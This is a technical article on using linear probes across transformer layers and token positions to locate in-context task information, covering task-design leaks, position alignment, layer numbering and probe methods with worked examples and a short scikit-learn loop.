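# Linear probes across layers and token positions as evidence of where language models store in-context task information

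## What the probes measure and why position matters

In-context learning is the performance of a task that a language model infers from its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. The prompt holds a few demonstrations, which are worked input-output pairs, and then a query, a new input whose output the model must produce. The prompt below puts a query after three antonym pairs that Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, use as their opening example:

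```
hot → cold
big → small
fast → slow
tall →
```

Given a list of English words paired with their opposites, a capable model can complete the last pair with "short", although no word in the prompt names the task. By the time the model predicts that answer, its internal state must differ from the state it would be in if the pairs were English words and their French translations. Probing studies try to find where in the model this difference is. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict a chosen label, in this case the task, while the model stays frozen. A probe may succeed on activations from one place and fail on activations from another. Whether this means the model stores the task at the first place depends on how a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, passes information between words.

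### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a row of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Suppose that every word, arrow and newline in the example is one token. The prompt then has fourteen positions:

| | Input | Arrow | Output | Newline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 1 hot | 2 → | 3 cold | 4 |
| Second demonstration | 5 big | 6 → | 7 small | 8 |
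| Third demonstration | 9 fast | 10 → | 11 slow | 12 |
| Query | 13 tall | 14 → | (answer) | |

Arrows and newlines are separators, formatting tokens that stay the same across tasks. Each arrow is also a pre-answer token because it comes directly before an output. The arrow at position 14 is the final prompt token, and the model predicts its answer from there.

For each token a transformer keeps one vector, the residual stream, and updates it at every layer. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers that depends on the token alone. Its value after layer $\ell$ at position $p$ is an activation, $h_\ell^{(p)}$. Each layer makes two additions to it. In a simplified form of the equations in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* by Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), leaving out a step that rescales each vector separately, they are

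$$m_\ell^{(p)} = h_{\ell-1}^{(p)} + \sum_{k}\sum_{j \le p} a^{k}_{p,j}\, h_{\ell-1}^{(j)} W^{k}, \qquad h_\ell^{(p)} = m_\ell^{(p)} + \mathrm{FFN}\big(m_\ell^{(p)}\big).$$

The first addition comes from attention. Each attention head $k$ compares the vector at position $p$ with the vectors at positions $j$ up to $p$ to compute weights $a_{p,j}$ that sum to one. The head then adds a weighted mixture of those vectors, transformed by its own learned matrix $W^k$, to the stream at $p$. The second addition comes from a feedforward network whose only input is the vector at $p$. After the last layer $L$, one more matrix turns $h_L^{(14)}$ into probabilities for the next token.

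*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these steps as reading from and writing to the residual stream. It analyzes toy models with at most two layers and no feedforward networks, but large models have the same additive structure. Because every update is an addition, the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers wrote, and information persists until a later layer deletes it. Elhage and colleagues also believe that part of the stream at one token often holds information about other tokens, which is why the activation at an arrow can hold information about antonyms.

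### The causal mask

The condition $j \le p$ in the attention sum is the causal mask. It ensures that the activation $h_\ell^{(p)}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $p$ depends only on tokens 1 to $p$. This follows by induction on the layers. The embedding at $p$ depends only on token $p$. If every activation at layer $\ell-1$ depends only on tokens up to its own position, then so does $h_\ell^{(p)}$, because the layer uses only positions up to $p$. Information moves between positions only through attention, because the feedforward network and the rescaling work on each position separately.

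*Sightline* (2026), a paper on data flow in applications built around language models, covers two architectures that move information between tokens differently from a transformer with full attention. Models with sliding-window layers set attention weights outside a fixed window to zero in those layers, so information from further back must travel in several hops. Hybrid models replace some of their attention with state-space layers, which also carry information from one token to the next, so attention is not the only way information moves between positions in these models.

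In the antonym prompt, the causal mask determines which tokens can affect the activations at each position. At position 2, the model has processed only "hot →". A probe that beats chance there must be using the input word, perhaps because only the antonym prompts in the study begin with adjectives, rather than a task the model inferred from a pair. Position 3 completes the first pair, so it is the earliest position where the relation between input and output can appear. Positions 1 to 12 precede the query, so their activations, including any task information they hold, are identical whether the query is "tall" or "wet".

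Position 14, by contrast, holds an arrow whose embedding is the same for every task, so all its information about the task must arrive by attention. Depth limits what can arrive, because an attention head in layer $\ell$ draws on other positions as they stood after layer $\ell-1$. If "antonym" becomes explicit at position 11 only after layer 10, then layer 11 is the first at which a head can carry it to position 14. A head in layer 6 can use only the less processed information available at that depth. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a head must therefore sometimes recompute what an earlier token's stream also computes, because the earlier stream computes it only at a later layer. Knowing only the layer or only the position therefore tells us little about where task information is.

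### Probes and the accuracy map

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the general form of the method. A model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output and produces an intermediate representation $f_\ell(x)$ on the way. The probe is a second function, $g$, that maps $f_\ell(x)$ to a property $z$. For in-context tasks, $x$ is a whole prompt, the representation is the activation at one layer and position, and $z$ is task identity, the label saying which of a fixed set of tasks the demonstrations show. A linear probe has the form

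$$\hat z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W h_\ell^{(p)} + b\big),$$

where the softmax turns the scores into one probability per task. Researchers fit the weights $W$ and the bias $b$ on activations from many prompts, then measure accuracy on prompts they held out. With $K$ equally frequent tasks, guessing scores $1/K$.

Repeating this for each layer and position gives the accuracy map, which records the probe's held-out accuracy at every measured pair $(\ell, p)$. A full map for a 28-layer model and the fourteen-token prompt would require 392 probes, but most studies use fewer. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, probed three positions in five-demonstration prompts, using eight tasks and the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Their probe was a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an activation to the task with the closest average activation and also has linear boundaries.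 At the last token of the demonstrations, it scored 100% at layers 4, 12 and 20. At the first token of the query, it scored 62.5%, 83.3% and 75.0% at those layers, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

It makes sense to probe the residual stream rather than individual heads or neurons because, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a proposition, the stream is the only channel that carries information between a transformer's components across layers and positions. Any information about the demonstrations that reaches later layers must therefore pass through some cell of the layer-by-position map.

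### Where the method came from

Belinkov traces probing classifiers in language processing to work from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings. The layerwise linear probe came a year later, in image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of trained image networks and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into the ImageNet categories, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block measured.

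Alain and Bengio explained that deeper layers can be better for predicting the label because the network rearranges information into a form that a linear classifier can use. They noted that this improvement seems to contradict the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory under which no layer can hold more information about the input than the layer before it. They illustrated their explanation with a photograph of a lion beside the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes hold more information, but only the photograph would let a person react to the lion in time.

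The same limit applies to text. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves that a language model's representation of a sentence cannot contain more information about a grammatical label than the sentence does. For the antonym prompt, writing $T$ for the task and $I$ for mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another), the bound at a single position is

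$$I\big(T;\, h_\ell^{(p)}\big) \le I\big(T;\, \text{tokens } 1,\dots,p\big).$$

Transformers add a complication that the image networks lacked, because a single position can gain a lot of information from one layer to the next even though the layer as a whole cannot. Position 14, an arrow, starts with no information about the task and acquires it through attention. When probe accuracy rises with depth at such a position, information may have arrived from other positions, or the model may have converted information already there into a linear form. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, since the information may be present in a form that no linear probe can recover.

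### Task vectors and function vectors

Two 2023 papers that did not depend on probes gave the question of where a language model holds an in-context task its present form. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposed that the model works in two stages. Up to some middle layer, it compresses the demonstrations into one vector in the stream at the final arrow; after that layer, it applies the vector to the query. To separate the stages, Hendel and colleagues ran the demonstrations with a dummy query, copied the activation at the final arrow, and wrote it over the arrow's activation in a prompt with a new query and no demonstrations. The model then performed the task with most of its usual accuracy. They called the copied activation a task vector, a name borrowed from earlier work in which it meant a direction in a model's weight space. Both senses are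 still in use.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether any hidden state encodes the task itself, and specified that they wanted causal features rather than correlations. They looked for attention heads whose output at the final prompt token made the correct answer more likely when transplanted into prompts with scrambled pairs. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they took the ten strongest heads, averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, and summed the averages to get the function vector. Cheng and Zhang cite both 2023 papers as linear probing work, which is misleading because the central evidence in both papers comes from interventions on the model.

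Both papers report findings about the end of the prompt but leave open what happens before it. The heads that Todd and colleagues identified attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations, which in the antonym prompt are positions 3, 7 and 11. Those positions may already hold a complete "antonym" label that the heads carry forward, or they may hold only evidence, such as the fact that "cold" followed "hot", which the model combines at the final token. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) leans towards the second account, conjecturing that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations before it. Kharlapenko and colleagues found some of both in Gemma-1 2B. They distinguished features that detect, earlier in the prompt, that a task has taken place from features that trigger its execution, and about 90% of the execution features' activity fell on arrows.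 Mapping probe accuracy over every position helps less than one might hope in deciding between the two accounts.

### Three meanings of "stored"

Suppose a probe identifies the antonym task perfectly at layer 10 and position 12, the newline after "slow". Saying the model "stores" the task there could mean that the task is decodable, so a classifier can predict it from the activation. It could also mean that the model had computed the task at that position, or moved it there, by layer 10. Or it could mean that the model causally uses the task information in that activation, so changing the activation would change the answer.

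A probe measures whether information can be decoded from an activation. It gives only partial evidence of where that information came from, mostly because the causal mask limits each position to drawing on itself and earlier positions. A newline has the same embedding in every prompt, so above-chance accuracy on a newline at position 12 shows that attention brought in something that differs between tasks. We can't tell from the accuracy whether attention delivered a ready-made task label or the raw words, from which the feedforward network at position 12 then worked out the task. High accuracy at layer 10 also doesn't show that the information arrived or was computed at that layer, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote.

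A probe by itself gives no evidence that the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov explains that researchers train the probe separately from the model, and that its score never involves the model's own predictions. In a transformer, for example, the last-layer activation at position 11 cannot affect the answer, because last-layer attention uses activations from the layer before and the answer is computed from $h_L^{(14)}$ alone. A probe might score 100% on the activation at position 11, but replacing that activation with noise would not change the answer.

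Experiments also find a gap between what probes can decode and what the model uses in cases where the architecture does not force one. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) trained probes to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, which they did with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of the model. Differences in prompt format explained the whole separation. The model's reasoning behaviour did not vary with the category, and interventions found no functional link between the separated activations and the reasoning.

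Philosophers have argued over whether decodable information counts as a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, one of which is that the system must use the information to perform its task. *Use and usability* (2026) similarly argues that information in the brain may not count, even if a hypothetical decoder could read it, when no projection makes it available to the rest of the system. In a transformer, the projections are attention heads. Information about antonyms at positions 1 to 12 can affect the word after "tall →" only if a head at a later position reads it, at a layer where it is already present.

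## Choosing the tasks, the prompts and the token positions

Any difference between the prompts for two tasks can help a probe tell the tasks apart. If the tasks are English-to-French translation and addition, the probe only has to detect French words or digits. Such a difference is a leak, because it reveals the task without any comparison of inputs with outputs. A high score that relies on a leak is not evidence that the model inferred a rule. What a high score can show therefore depends on the choice of tasks and on the token position, since only some positions leak.

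### Outputs that give away the task

Cheng and Zhang's eight tasks leak heavily. For the first four they drew words from a list of 500 common English words.

| Task | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Uppercase | words of 4–8 letters | the word in capitals |
| First letter | words of 4–8 letters | one lowercase letter |
| Repeat word | words of 4–8 letters | the word twice |
| Length | words of 3–10 letters | a number from 3 to 10 |
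| Doubling | integers from 1 to 50 | an even number from 2 to 100 |
| Sentiment | 100 clearly positive or negative words | "positive" or "negative" |
| Antonym | adjectives from 80 pairs | the opposite adjective |
| Pattern completion | sequences such as "A B A B A" | a capital letter from A to E |

A person could name the task almost every time from the last output token of one of these prompts alone. "CAT" indicates uppercase, "positive" indicates sentiment and a lone "b" indicates first letter. The two number tasks share only the outputs 4, 6, 8 and 10, and doubling produces those for just four of its fifty inputs. Repeating a word and giving an antonym both end in a lowercase word, but the antonyms come from a short list of adjectives. The inputs also help identify the task, since only doubling starts from numbers. So the probe's score of 75.0% at the last demonstration token after a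 single layer is not surprising.

In this set, task identity and output format are nearly the same variable. A probe could score perfectly whether the model represents the task "write the word in capitals" or only the fact that the outputs are capitalised. Cheng and Zhang concluded from interventions that the model encodes output templates rather than abstract tasks, a distinction they could not have drawn from their probes.

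*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a distinction that Pan and colleagues drew in 2023 between task recognition and task learning. Task recognition means recognising the label space, the set of possible outputs, while task learning means learning how inputs map to those outputs. When every task has its own label space, a probe at an output token can score highly from task recognition alone.

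Probing results from a narrow set of tasks may not generalize to others. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) objects that Cho and colleagues, who also relied on probes, tested only semantic text classification, such as sentiment. In these tasks, inputs are typically either similar or opposite in meaning, so a model can find the demonstrations most similar to the query and copy their labels. These experiments cannot show whether the same mechanism works for English-to-French translation, where the demonstrations need not resemble the query.

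### Shared vocabulary and similar inputs

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, began with fourteen tasks that also differ in vocabulary. They include naming a country's capital, translating into French and counting the fruits in a list. Acknowledging that vocabulary might explain part of their probes' success, they repeated the measurement on nine list operations that draw on the same words, and accuracy remained high. The words no longer give away the task in this smaller set, but the number of words still does:

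| Words in the input | Words in the output | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | pick the first; pick the middle; pick the last |
| 3 | 2 | pick the first and last |
| 5 | 3 | pick the first, middle and last |
| 3 | 3 | reverse the list; move the first word to the end |
| 5 | 5 | reverse the list; move the first word to the end |

How far could a classifier get by counting words alone? For any surface feature $s$, the best possible accuracy is

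$$\sum_s \max_t P(t, s),$$

where $P(t,s)$ is the share of prompts that show task $t$ and have feature $s$. In words, the classifier picks the most frequent task for each value of the feature. With nine equally frequent tasks and five combinations of input and output length, that gives $5/9$, or about 56%, against 11% for guessing. Only accuracy above 56% requires information about which words the operation picks or how it orders them.

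In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) designed two families of tasks, each with similar inputs. In one family, the input is a sentence from the *Wall Street Journal* and the output is its first noun, adjective, verb, adverb, preposition or pronoun. In the other, the input is a pair of five-digit binary numbers and the output is the result of AND, NAND, OR, NOR, XOR or XNOR. Each family also has a Null class with no rule to infer, in which the output is a random word from the sentence or a random string of binary digits. Han and colleagues chose similar inputs because their measure of how well tasks separate is informative only if the tasks are similar enough to confuse, which they state as a limitation of their method.

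Even in these sets, the outputs reveal something about the task. If the input bits are random, AND and NOR produce a 1 a quarter of the time, OR and NAND three quarters of the time, and XOR, XNOR and the Null class half of the time. A classifier that measured only the share of ones could therefore sort the seven classes into three groups. Han and colleagues found that the activations for XOR and XNOR overlapped with those for Null, and suggested that the model had learned these operations less well in pretraining, perhaps because they are rarer in text. The same overlap would appear if the activations reflected only the share of ones. Output statistics are unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because in the other family prepositions also overlapped with Null, and words such as "of" and "in" ought to be easy to recognise. The model also performed poorly on the overlapping tasks,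 as one would expect if it had failed to infer them.

Fixed text can also reveal the task to the probe. In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues named the task in the prompt, for example by telling the model to find the first noun in the sentence. Decodability rose sharply, and for the binary operations it was high from the earliest layers. They cautioned that the probe may have picked up the difference in wording. A study of what a model infers from demonstrations should leave such instructions out or use the same one for every task.

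### A small task set built by hand

Three operations on a list, picking its first, middle or last item, are enough to build a set with few leaks. Here is a prompt for the first-item task with two demonstrations:

```
lamp river coat → lamp
stone bread cloud → stone
glass horse piano →
```

For the middle-item task the outputs become "river" and "bread", and for the last-item task "coat" and "cloud". Nothing else changes. Suppose that every word, arrow and newline is one token, which gives sixteen positions, and that the researcher draws the words at random from one pool, never repeats a word between lists or within one, and uses the same lists for all three tasks. Writing $x_p$ for the token at position $p$ and $T$ for the task, the first demonstration then has these properties:

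$$I(T;\, x_1,\dots,x_4) = 0, \qquad I(T;\, x_5) = 0, \qquad I(T;\, x_1,\dots,x_5) = \log_2 3 \approx 1.58 \text{ bits}.$$

The list alone carries no information about the task. The output word alone doesn't either, because "lamp" is equally likely to be the output of any of the tasks. Together they determine the task, so above-chance probe accuracy at position 5 means that the model has related the output to the list.

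Tokenization can spoil this design because many tokenizers join a space to the word that follows it. "Stone" at the start of a line is then a different token from "stone" after an arrow, while "bread" and "cloud" have a space before them in both places. As a result, the output repeats an earlier token exactly in the middle-item and last-item tasks, but never in the first-item task. Starting every line with a space or a fixed label such as "List:" removes the difference. Lists in a conventional order would also leak information about the task, because with weekdays, for instance, "Monday" would be the output of the first-item task far more often than of the others.

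A subtler problem is that the model can relate "stone" to its list without having inferred a task. An attention head that finds the earlier copy of the output word could bring along information about where in the list it stood, and a probe could read the answer from that. A Null class in the manner of Han and colleagues helps here. Its outputs are items picked at random from each list, so every single demonstration looks like one of the three real tasks. With four equally frequent classes, a probe that picks up only the latest match gets every real task right and every Null prompt wrong, for an accuracy of 75%. Combining $n$ demonstrations allows

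$$1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{n-1},$$

because a Null prompt passes for a real task only if its random picks happen to agree. That is 92% for two demonstrations and 99.7% for five. Accuracy above 75% at the last output token thus indicates that information from several demonstrations has come together there.

### Balanced classes, chance level and word pools

Chance accuracy is $1/K$ for $K$ tasks only if the classes are balanced, with the same number of prompts for each task. If 60% of the prompts showed the first-item task, a classifier that always answered "first" would score 60%. Li and colleagues had 512 input-output pairs for most tasks, 494 for the makers of products and 197 for capitals. But they took 100 activations per task at each layer and token, which keeps chance at $1/14$, or 7.1%. With Han and colleagues' seven classes per family, counting Null, chance is 14.3%.

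Besides equal class sizes, the tasks should have matching distributions of demonstration count, list length and word length. Where the design makes that impossible, the formula for the best accuracy from a surface feature gives a more realistic baseline than $1/K$.

Researchers use separate word pools for two purposes, and a study may achieve only one of them. Cheng and Zhang used different inputs for demonstrations and queries, which stops the model from copying an answer out of the prompt. A probing study also has to use different words in the probe's training prompts and its held-out prompts. Otherwise the probe may learn to associate certain adjectives with the antonym task and then be tested on the same adjectives. For sentiment, no split of the inputs can stop the probe from relying on repeated words, because every demonstration ends in one of the same two words.

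In the list set, words are unrelated to tasks by design, but a small sample can still link them by chance. Among a few dozen training prompts, for example, "cloud" might be an output only in the last-item task. Drawing the training prompts from 200 words and the held-out prompts from a different 100 prevents such a link from raising the test score. Each set of lists appears once per task, so all its versions should go on the same side of the split.

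### What a probe can show at each position

The positions in the table refer to the list prompt above.

| Position | Text processed so far | Does the token itself differ by task? | What above-chance accuracy can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last output token of a demonstration (11, "stone") | Both demonstrations | Not in the list set; in Cheng and Zhang's tasks, nearly always | In the list set, that the model has related outputs to inputs; with leaking outputs, perhaps only the form of the word |
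| Newline after it (12) | Both demonstrations | No | That attention brought in task-dependent information, which may still be the form of the output |
| Pre-answer token in a demonstration (10, arrow) | The first demonstration and the second list | No | That information from the first demonstration reached this token before the second output appeared |
| First query token (13, "glass") | Both demonstrations and one query word | Not in the list set; yes if tasks take different kinds of input | In the list set, that information from the demonstrations arrived; otherwise perhaps only the kind of input |
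| Final prompt token (16, arrow) | The whole prompt | No | That task-dependent information arrived, or that the model has prepared an answer typical of the task |

Probing a constant token, such as a newline, offers limited protection because a single attention head in the first layer can copy information about the preceding output, such as "CAT" or "10", to that token. If the outputs reveal the task, the separators after them can reveal it too, from the first layer onwards.

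At position 4, the arrow in the first demonstration, the model has processed a list but no output. In the list set, a probe there must score at chance, so this position offers an easy check of the whole design. A higher score would mean that the word lists differ between tasks or that the code has mixed up positions. On Cheng and Zhang's tasks, the same probe could separate numbers from words before the first output appears.

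At the final prompt token, the answer can also leak the task, because the activation in the last layers must specify the answer. A probe can identify a task from answers with a distinctive form, such as "CAT" or "10". In the list set, the answer is a random word such as "glass", which helps identify the task only in combination with the query.

### Different names for the same tokens

Researchers have no common vocabulary for positions.

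| Work | Name | Tokens it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Zhang | separator | Not defined; presumably the newline between the last demonstration and the query |
| Cheng and Zhang | query positions | Tokens after the final "Input:" |
| Li and colleagues | format tokens | "Q", its colon, the newline before "A", "A" and its colon |
| Han and colleagues | token immediately before the answer | The final prompt token |

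Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, divide prompts into template, stopword and content tokens. Template tokens are the fixed parts of the prompt, such as "Article:" and "Answer:". Within the input text, punctuation and conjunctions are stopword tokens, and everything else is a content token. A comma inside a news article is thus a stopword token, although a study of lists might call it a separator. Bai and colleagues found that the query depended more on the activations of template and stopword tokens than on those of content tokens, which is a good reason to include separators in an accuracy map.

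Even "the newline" is ambiguous. Li and colleagues probed the newline between the question and answer lines, before the demonstration's output. The newline at position 12 of the list prompt comes after the output. With only one demonstration, a probe could identify the task only from the newline after the output.

Cheng and Zhang do not make clear which token they call `first_query_token`. Their description of query positions would make it the first token of the query's own input, such as "cat" or "5". Their noise experiment supports this reading, since disturbing the position in layers 0 to 14 removed between 53% and 100% of the model's accuracy, as one would expect if the noise destroyed the word the model had to work on. The probe results suggest a different token. At layer 0 the probe scored 12.5%, no better than guessing, although it should have separated "5" from "cat" easily. That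 score makes more sense if the position holds a token that is the same in every prompt, such as the "Input" that opens the query line. If the token was the query word, the scores at later layers partly reflect the kind of input each task takes, whereas if it was "Input", everything the probe found had arrived by attention from the demonstrations.

### Aligning prompts of different lengths

A probe needs one activation per prompt, taken from comparable positions, but prompts rarely have the same length. In Cheng and Zhang's tasks, the average output takes 1.0 tokens for sentiment, 1.8 for uppercase and 2.0 for doubling. After five demonstrations, the outputs alone make a doubling prompt five tokens longer on average than a sentiment prompt. Taking position 30 from both would compare a word in one with a colon in the other, and the probe could identify the task from the kind of token.

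It is safer to define positions by role, for example as the last token of the third output. Li and colleagues did this for their format tokens, but the positions in their map of the whole prompt are only approximate, because they aligned sequences of different lengths to draw it. A researcher can reliably find positions defined by role by tokenizing the complete prompt and using each token's character span, which many tokenizers can return. Tokenizing the pieces separately and adding up their lengths can give wrong positions, because a tokenizer may merge characters across the boundary between pieces.

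Restricting the vocabulary avoids most of these problems. Ransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* studies a model that follows random walks on a graph of words, and it uses only words that are a single token in the Llama-3.1-8B tokenizer. The list set can use the same filter, so that every prompt has sixteen tokens and a token's position determines its role. The filter is harder to apply to a task such as uppercase, since tokenizers often split words in capitals, and the last output token may then be a fragment such as "AIN".

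Even when token positions are aligned by role, a probe can still use prompt length to help identify the task. If prompts for one task are longer on average, the index of the final prompt token depends on the task. Some models, such as GPT-2, add a learned vector for the index to each token's embedding, so a linear probe can use it directly. Llama models encode position in the attention computation instead, but later activations can still contain some information about it.

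Printing the tokens of a few prompts from each task catches errors that a formula would miss. For example, Cheng and Zhang report that outputs of the length task average 2.0 tokens, although nearly all of them are single digits. The tokenizer probably makes the space before a digit a separate token. If so, the token directly before the digit is a space in the number tasks, while the token before the output in the word tasks is a colon. A probe trained on the token before the output could then separate the two groups perfectly using only that token's identity.

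### Numbering the layers

Here $h_0^{(p)}$ is the embedding and $h_1^{(p)}$ is the activation after the first layer. Published layer numbers often differ from this by one. Cheng and Zhang recorded the output of each layer and numbered the outputs from zero, so their layer 8 is $h_9$. They loaded the model with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which can also return all hidden states as a list. That list begins with the embedding, so entry 8 is their layer 7. Li and colleagues also count from zero. Han and colleagues count from one in their text but from zero in one plot, where "layer 4" is layer 5 in the text.

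A shift of one in layer numbering matters little in the middle of a 28-layer model, but at the lowest layer it determines whether any attention has taken place. At the embedding, a probe on a newline must score at chance, at least in models that do not add a position vector. Cheng and Zhang's probe scored 62.5% at the separator in layer 0. That score would indicate a mistake if layer 0 were the embedding, but it is what one would expect from attention to leaking outputs if layer 0 is the output of the first layer.

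Probing the embedding as well as every layer output takes little extra compute and tests the task set directly. A linear probe's accuracy on the embedding of the last output token shows how well the task can be identified from the word alone. For the three list operations, it should be 33%, which is chance.

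## Training the probes and computing accuracy at each layer

The three list tasks are small enough to show the whole procedure. Their prompts have sixteen tokens each, so for a 28-layer model the accuracy map, including the embedding, has 29 × 16 = 464 cells. The researcher runs each prompt through the model once, saves the activation for every cell, divides the prompts into a training set and a held-out set, and then fits and scores a new probe in each cell. With scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, the loop over cells takes a few lines:

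```python
for layer in range(29):
    for pos in range(16):
        X = acts[:, layer, pos]      # one activation per prompt
        probe = make_pipeline(StandardScaler(),
                              LogisticRegression(C=1.0, max_iter=2000))
        probe.fit(X[train], task[train])
        acc_map[layer, pos] = probe.score(X[test], task[test])
```

The lists `train` and `test` stay the same for every cell, so differences between cells can't come from different prompts. The usual plot is a heat map, with positions on one axis, layers on the other and a colour scale that starts at chance accuracy. If there are only a few positions, one curve per position is easier to read and leaves room for error bars.

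Cheng and Zhang saved each layer's output using hooks, functions that run whenever a chosen part of the model produces its output. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, a study of how models retrieve items from lists, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) saved the input of a layer instead, so the same layer number refers to activations one layer apart in the two studies. Each activation in Cheng and Zhang's model has 3,072 numbers. At two bytes per number, the 464 cells take up about 2.9 MB per prompt, or 2.9 GB for a thousand prompts.

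Mistakes at this stage can be hard to see in the finished map. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes one involving chat templates, which already insert the token that marks the start of a text. Tokenizing the templated text again added a second copy, and with it a probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUC of 0.53. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Removing the extra token changed both the score and the choice of layer.

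Some studies, such as *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), keep only prompts that the model answers correctly, so the map describes only successful runs. This filter can also unbalance the classes if the model fails more often on one task than on another. Researchers should therefore equalise the class sizes again after filtering.

### The nearest-centroid classifier

The simplest probe is the nearest-centroid classifier that Cheng and Zhang used. With $n_t$ training activations for task $t$, the centroid and the prediction are

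$$\mu_t = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i:\,t_i=t} h_i, \qquad \hat t = \arg\min_t \lVert h-\mu_t\rVert^2 .$$

Expanding the square shows why the boundaries are linear:

$$\lVert h-\mu_t\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\,\mu_t\cdot h + \lVert\mu_t\rVert^2 .$$

The term $\lVert h\rVert^2$ is the same for every task and can't affect which task wins. The classifier therefore picks the task with the highest score $\mu_t\cdot h - \tfrac12\lVert\mu_t\rVert^2$, which is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. Tasks $a$ and $b$ tie where

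$$(\mu_a-\mu_b)\cdot h = \tfrac12\big(\lVert\mu_a\rVert^2-\lVert\mu_b\rVert^2\big).$$

In two dimensions this is a straight line, and in more dimensions a flat hyperplane.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates. Three training prompts for the first-item task give (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 3), and three for the last-item task give (5, 1), (6, 0) and (7, 2). The centroids are (2, 3) and (6, 1). For a held-out activation at (5, 3), the squared distance is 9 + 0 = 9 to the first centroid and 1 + 4 = 5 to the second, so the probe predicts the last-item task. The formula for ties gives the boundary $-4x + 2y = -12$, or $y = 2x - 6$. At $x = 5$ the boundary is at $y = 4$, so the held-out point lies below it, on the same side as the last-item centroid.

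Multiplying the second coordinate of every point by ten moves the centroids to (2, 30) and (6, 10) and the held-out point to (5, 30), so the squared distances become 9 and 401. The probe now predicts the first-item task, although only the units have changed. In a real model, a few coordinates with unusually large values can dominate the distance in the same way. Standardisation prevents this by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both must be computed from the training set alone, because otherwise information about the held-out prompts enters the probe. Cheng and Zhang's formula uses raw distances.

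The nearest-centroid classifier has no settings to tune and works with few examples. Each centroid is the average activation for a task, the same kind of vector that Cheng and Zhang later inserted into the model to test whether doing so changed the answer. However, the classifier always separates two tasks along the direction between their centroids, even when activations within each task vary so much along that direction that another direction would separate the tasks better.

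### Regularised logistic regression

Logistic regression chooses its own directions. It uses the softmax probabilities $p(t \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)_t$ and looks for the weights that minimise

$$\tfrac12\lVert W\rVert^2 + C\sum_i -\log p(t_i \mid h_i).$$

The sum is small when the probe gives the correct tasks high probability. The first term, L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, and a smaller $C$ makes this penalty relatively stronger. Enouen and Galhotra used $C = 1$ on standardised activations, and *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also used $C = 1$ for a probe at every layer.

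The amount of regularisation at a given $C$ can vary with the scale of the activations and the number of training prompts. Without standardisation, coordinates with small values need larger weights and so incur a larger penalty. The loss is a sum over training prompts, so doubling their number weakens the penalty relative to the data. Maps from different models or task sets are easier to compare if the training sets are the same size.

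Li and colleagues instead trained linear decoders by gradient descent, for 20 passes over the data with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.01. With 1,050 training activations, this is about a hundred weight updates. Stopping after so few updates can act as regularisation, but a low score might also mean that training had not finished. In a later analysis they used L2-regularised logistic regression, which avoids this ambiguity if the optimiser runs to convergence.

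Logistic regression can learn to ignore directions in which activations vary for reasons unrelated to the task, so it is the better choice for testing whether a linear probe can decode the task at all. However, the same flexibility lets it memorise a small training set.

### The task decodability score

Han and colleagues used nearest neighbours instead of a trained probe. They collected $N = 100$ activations per task from the token before the answer, took each activation in turn, found the $k = 10$ nearest among all the others, and let those ten vote on the task. The task decodability score is the share of activations for which the vote is correct. With $K$ tasks and $\mathcal N_{10}(i)$ for the ten nearest neighbours of activation $i$,

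$$\mathrm{TD} = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{i=1}^{KN}\mathbf 1\Big[\,t_i = \arg\max_t \sum_{j\in\mathcal N_{10}(i)}\mathbf 1[t_j=t]\Big].$$

Each task family has seven classes, so its sum covers 700 activations. The method doesn't require a separate held-out set because no activation contributes to its own classification.

This nearest-neighbour score can be high even when no linear probe could separate the tasks. Suppose the activations lie along a single line, with the first-item task in two equal clusters at 0 and 10 and the last-item task in one cluster at 5. Nearest neighbours classify all of them correctly, but no single threshold separates the tasks, and both centroids are at 5. A high score therefore shows only that activations for the same task lie close together, possibly in several clusters.

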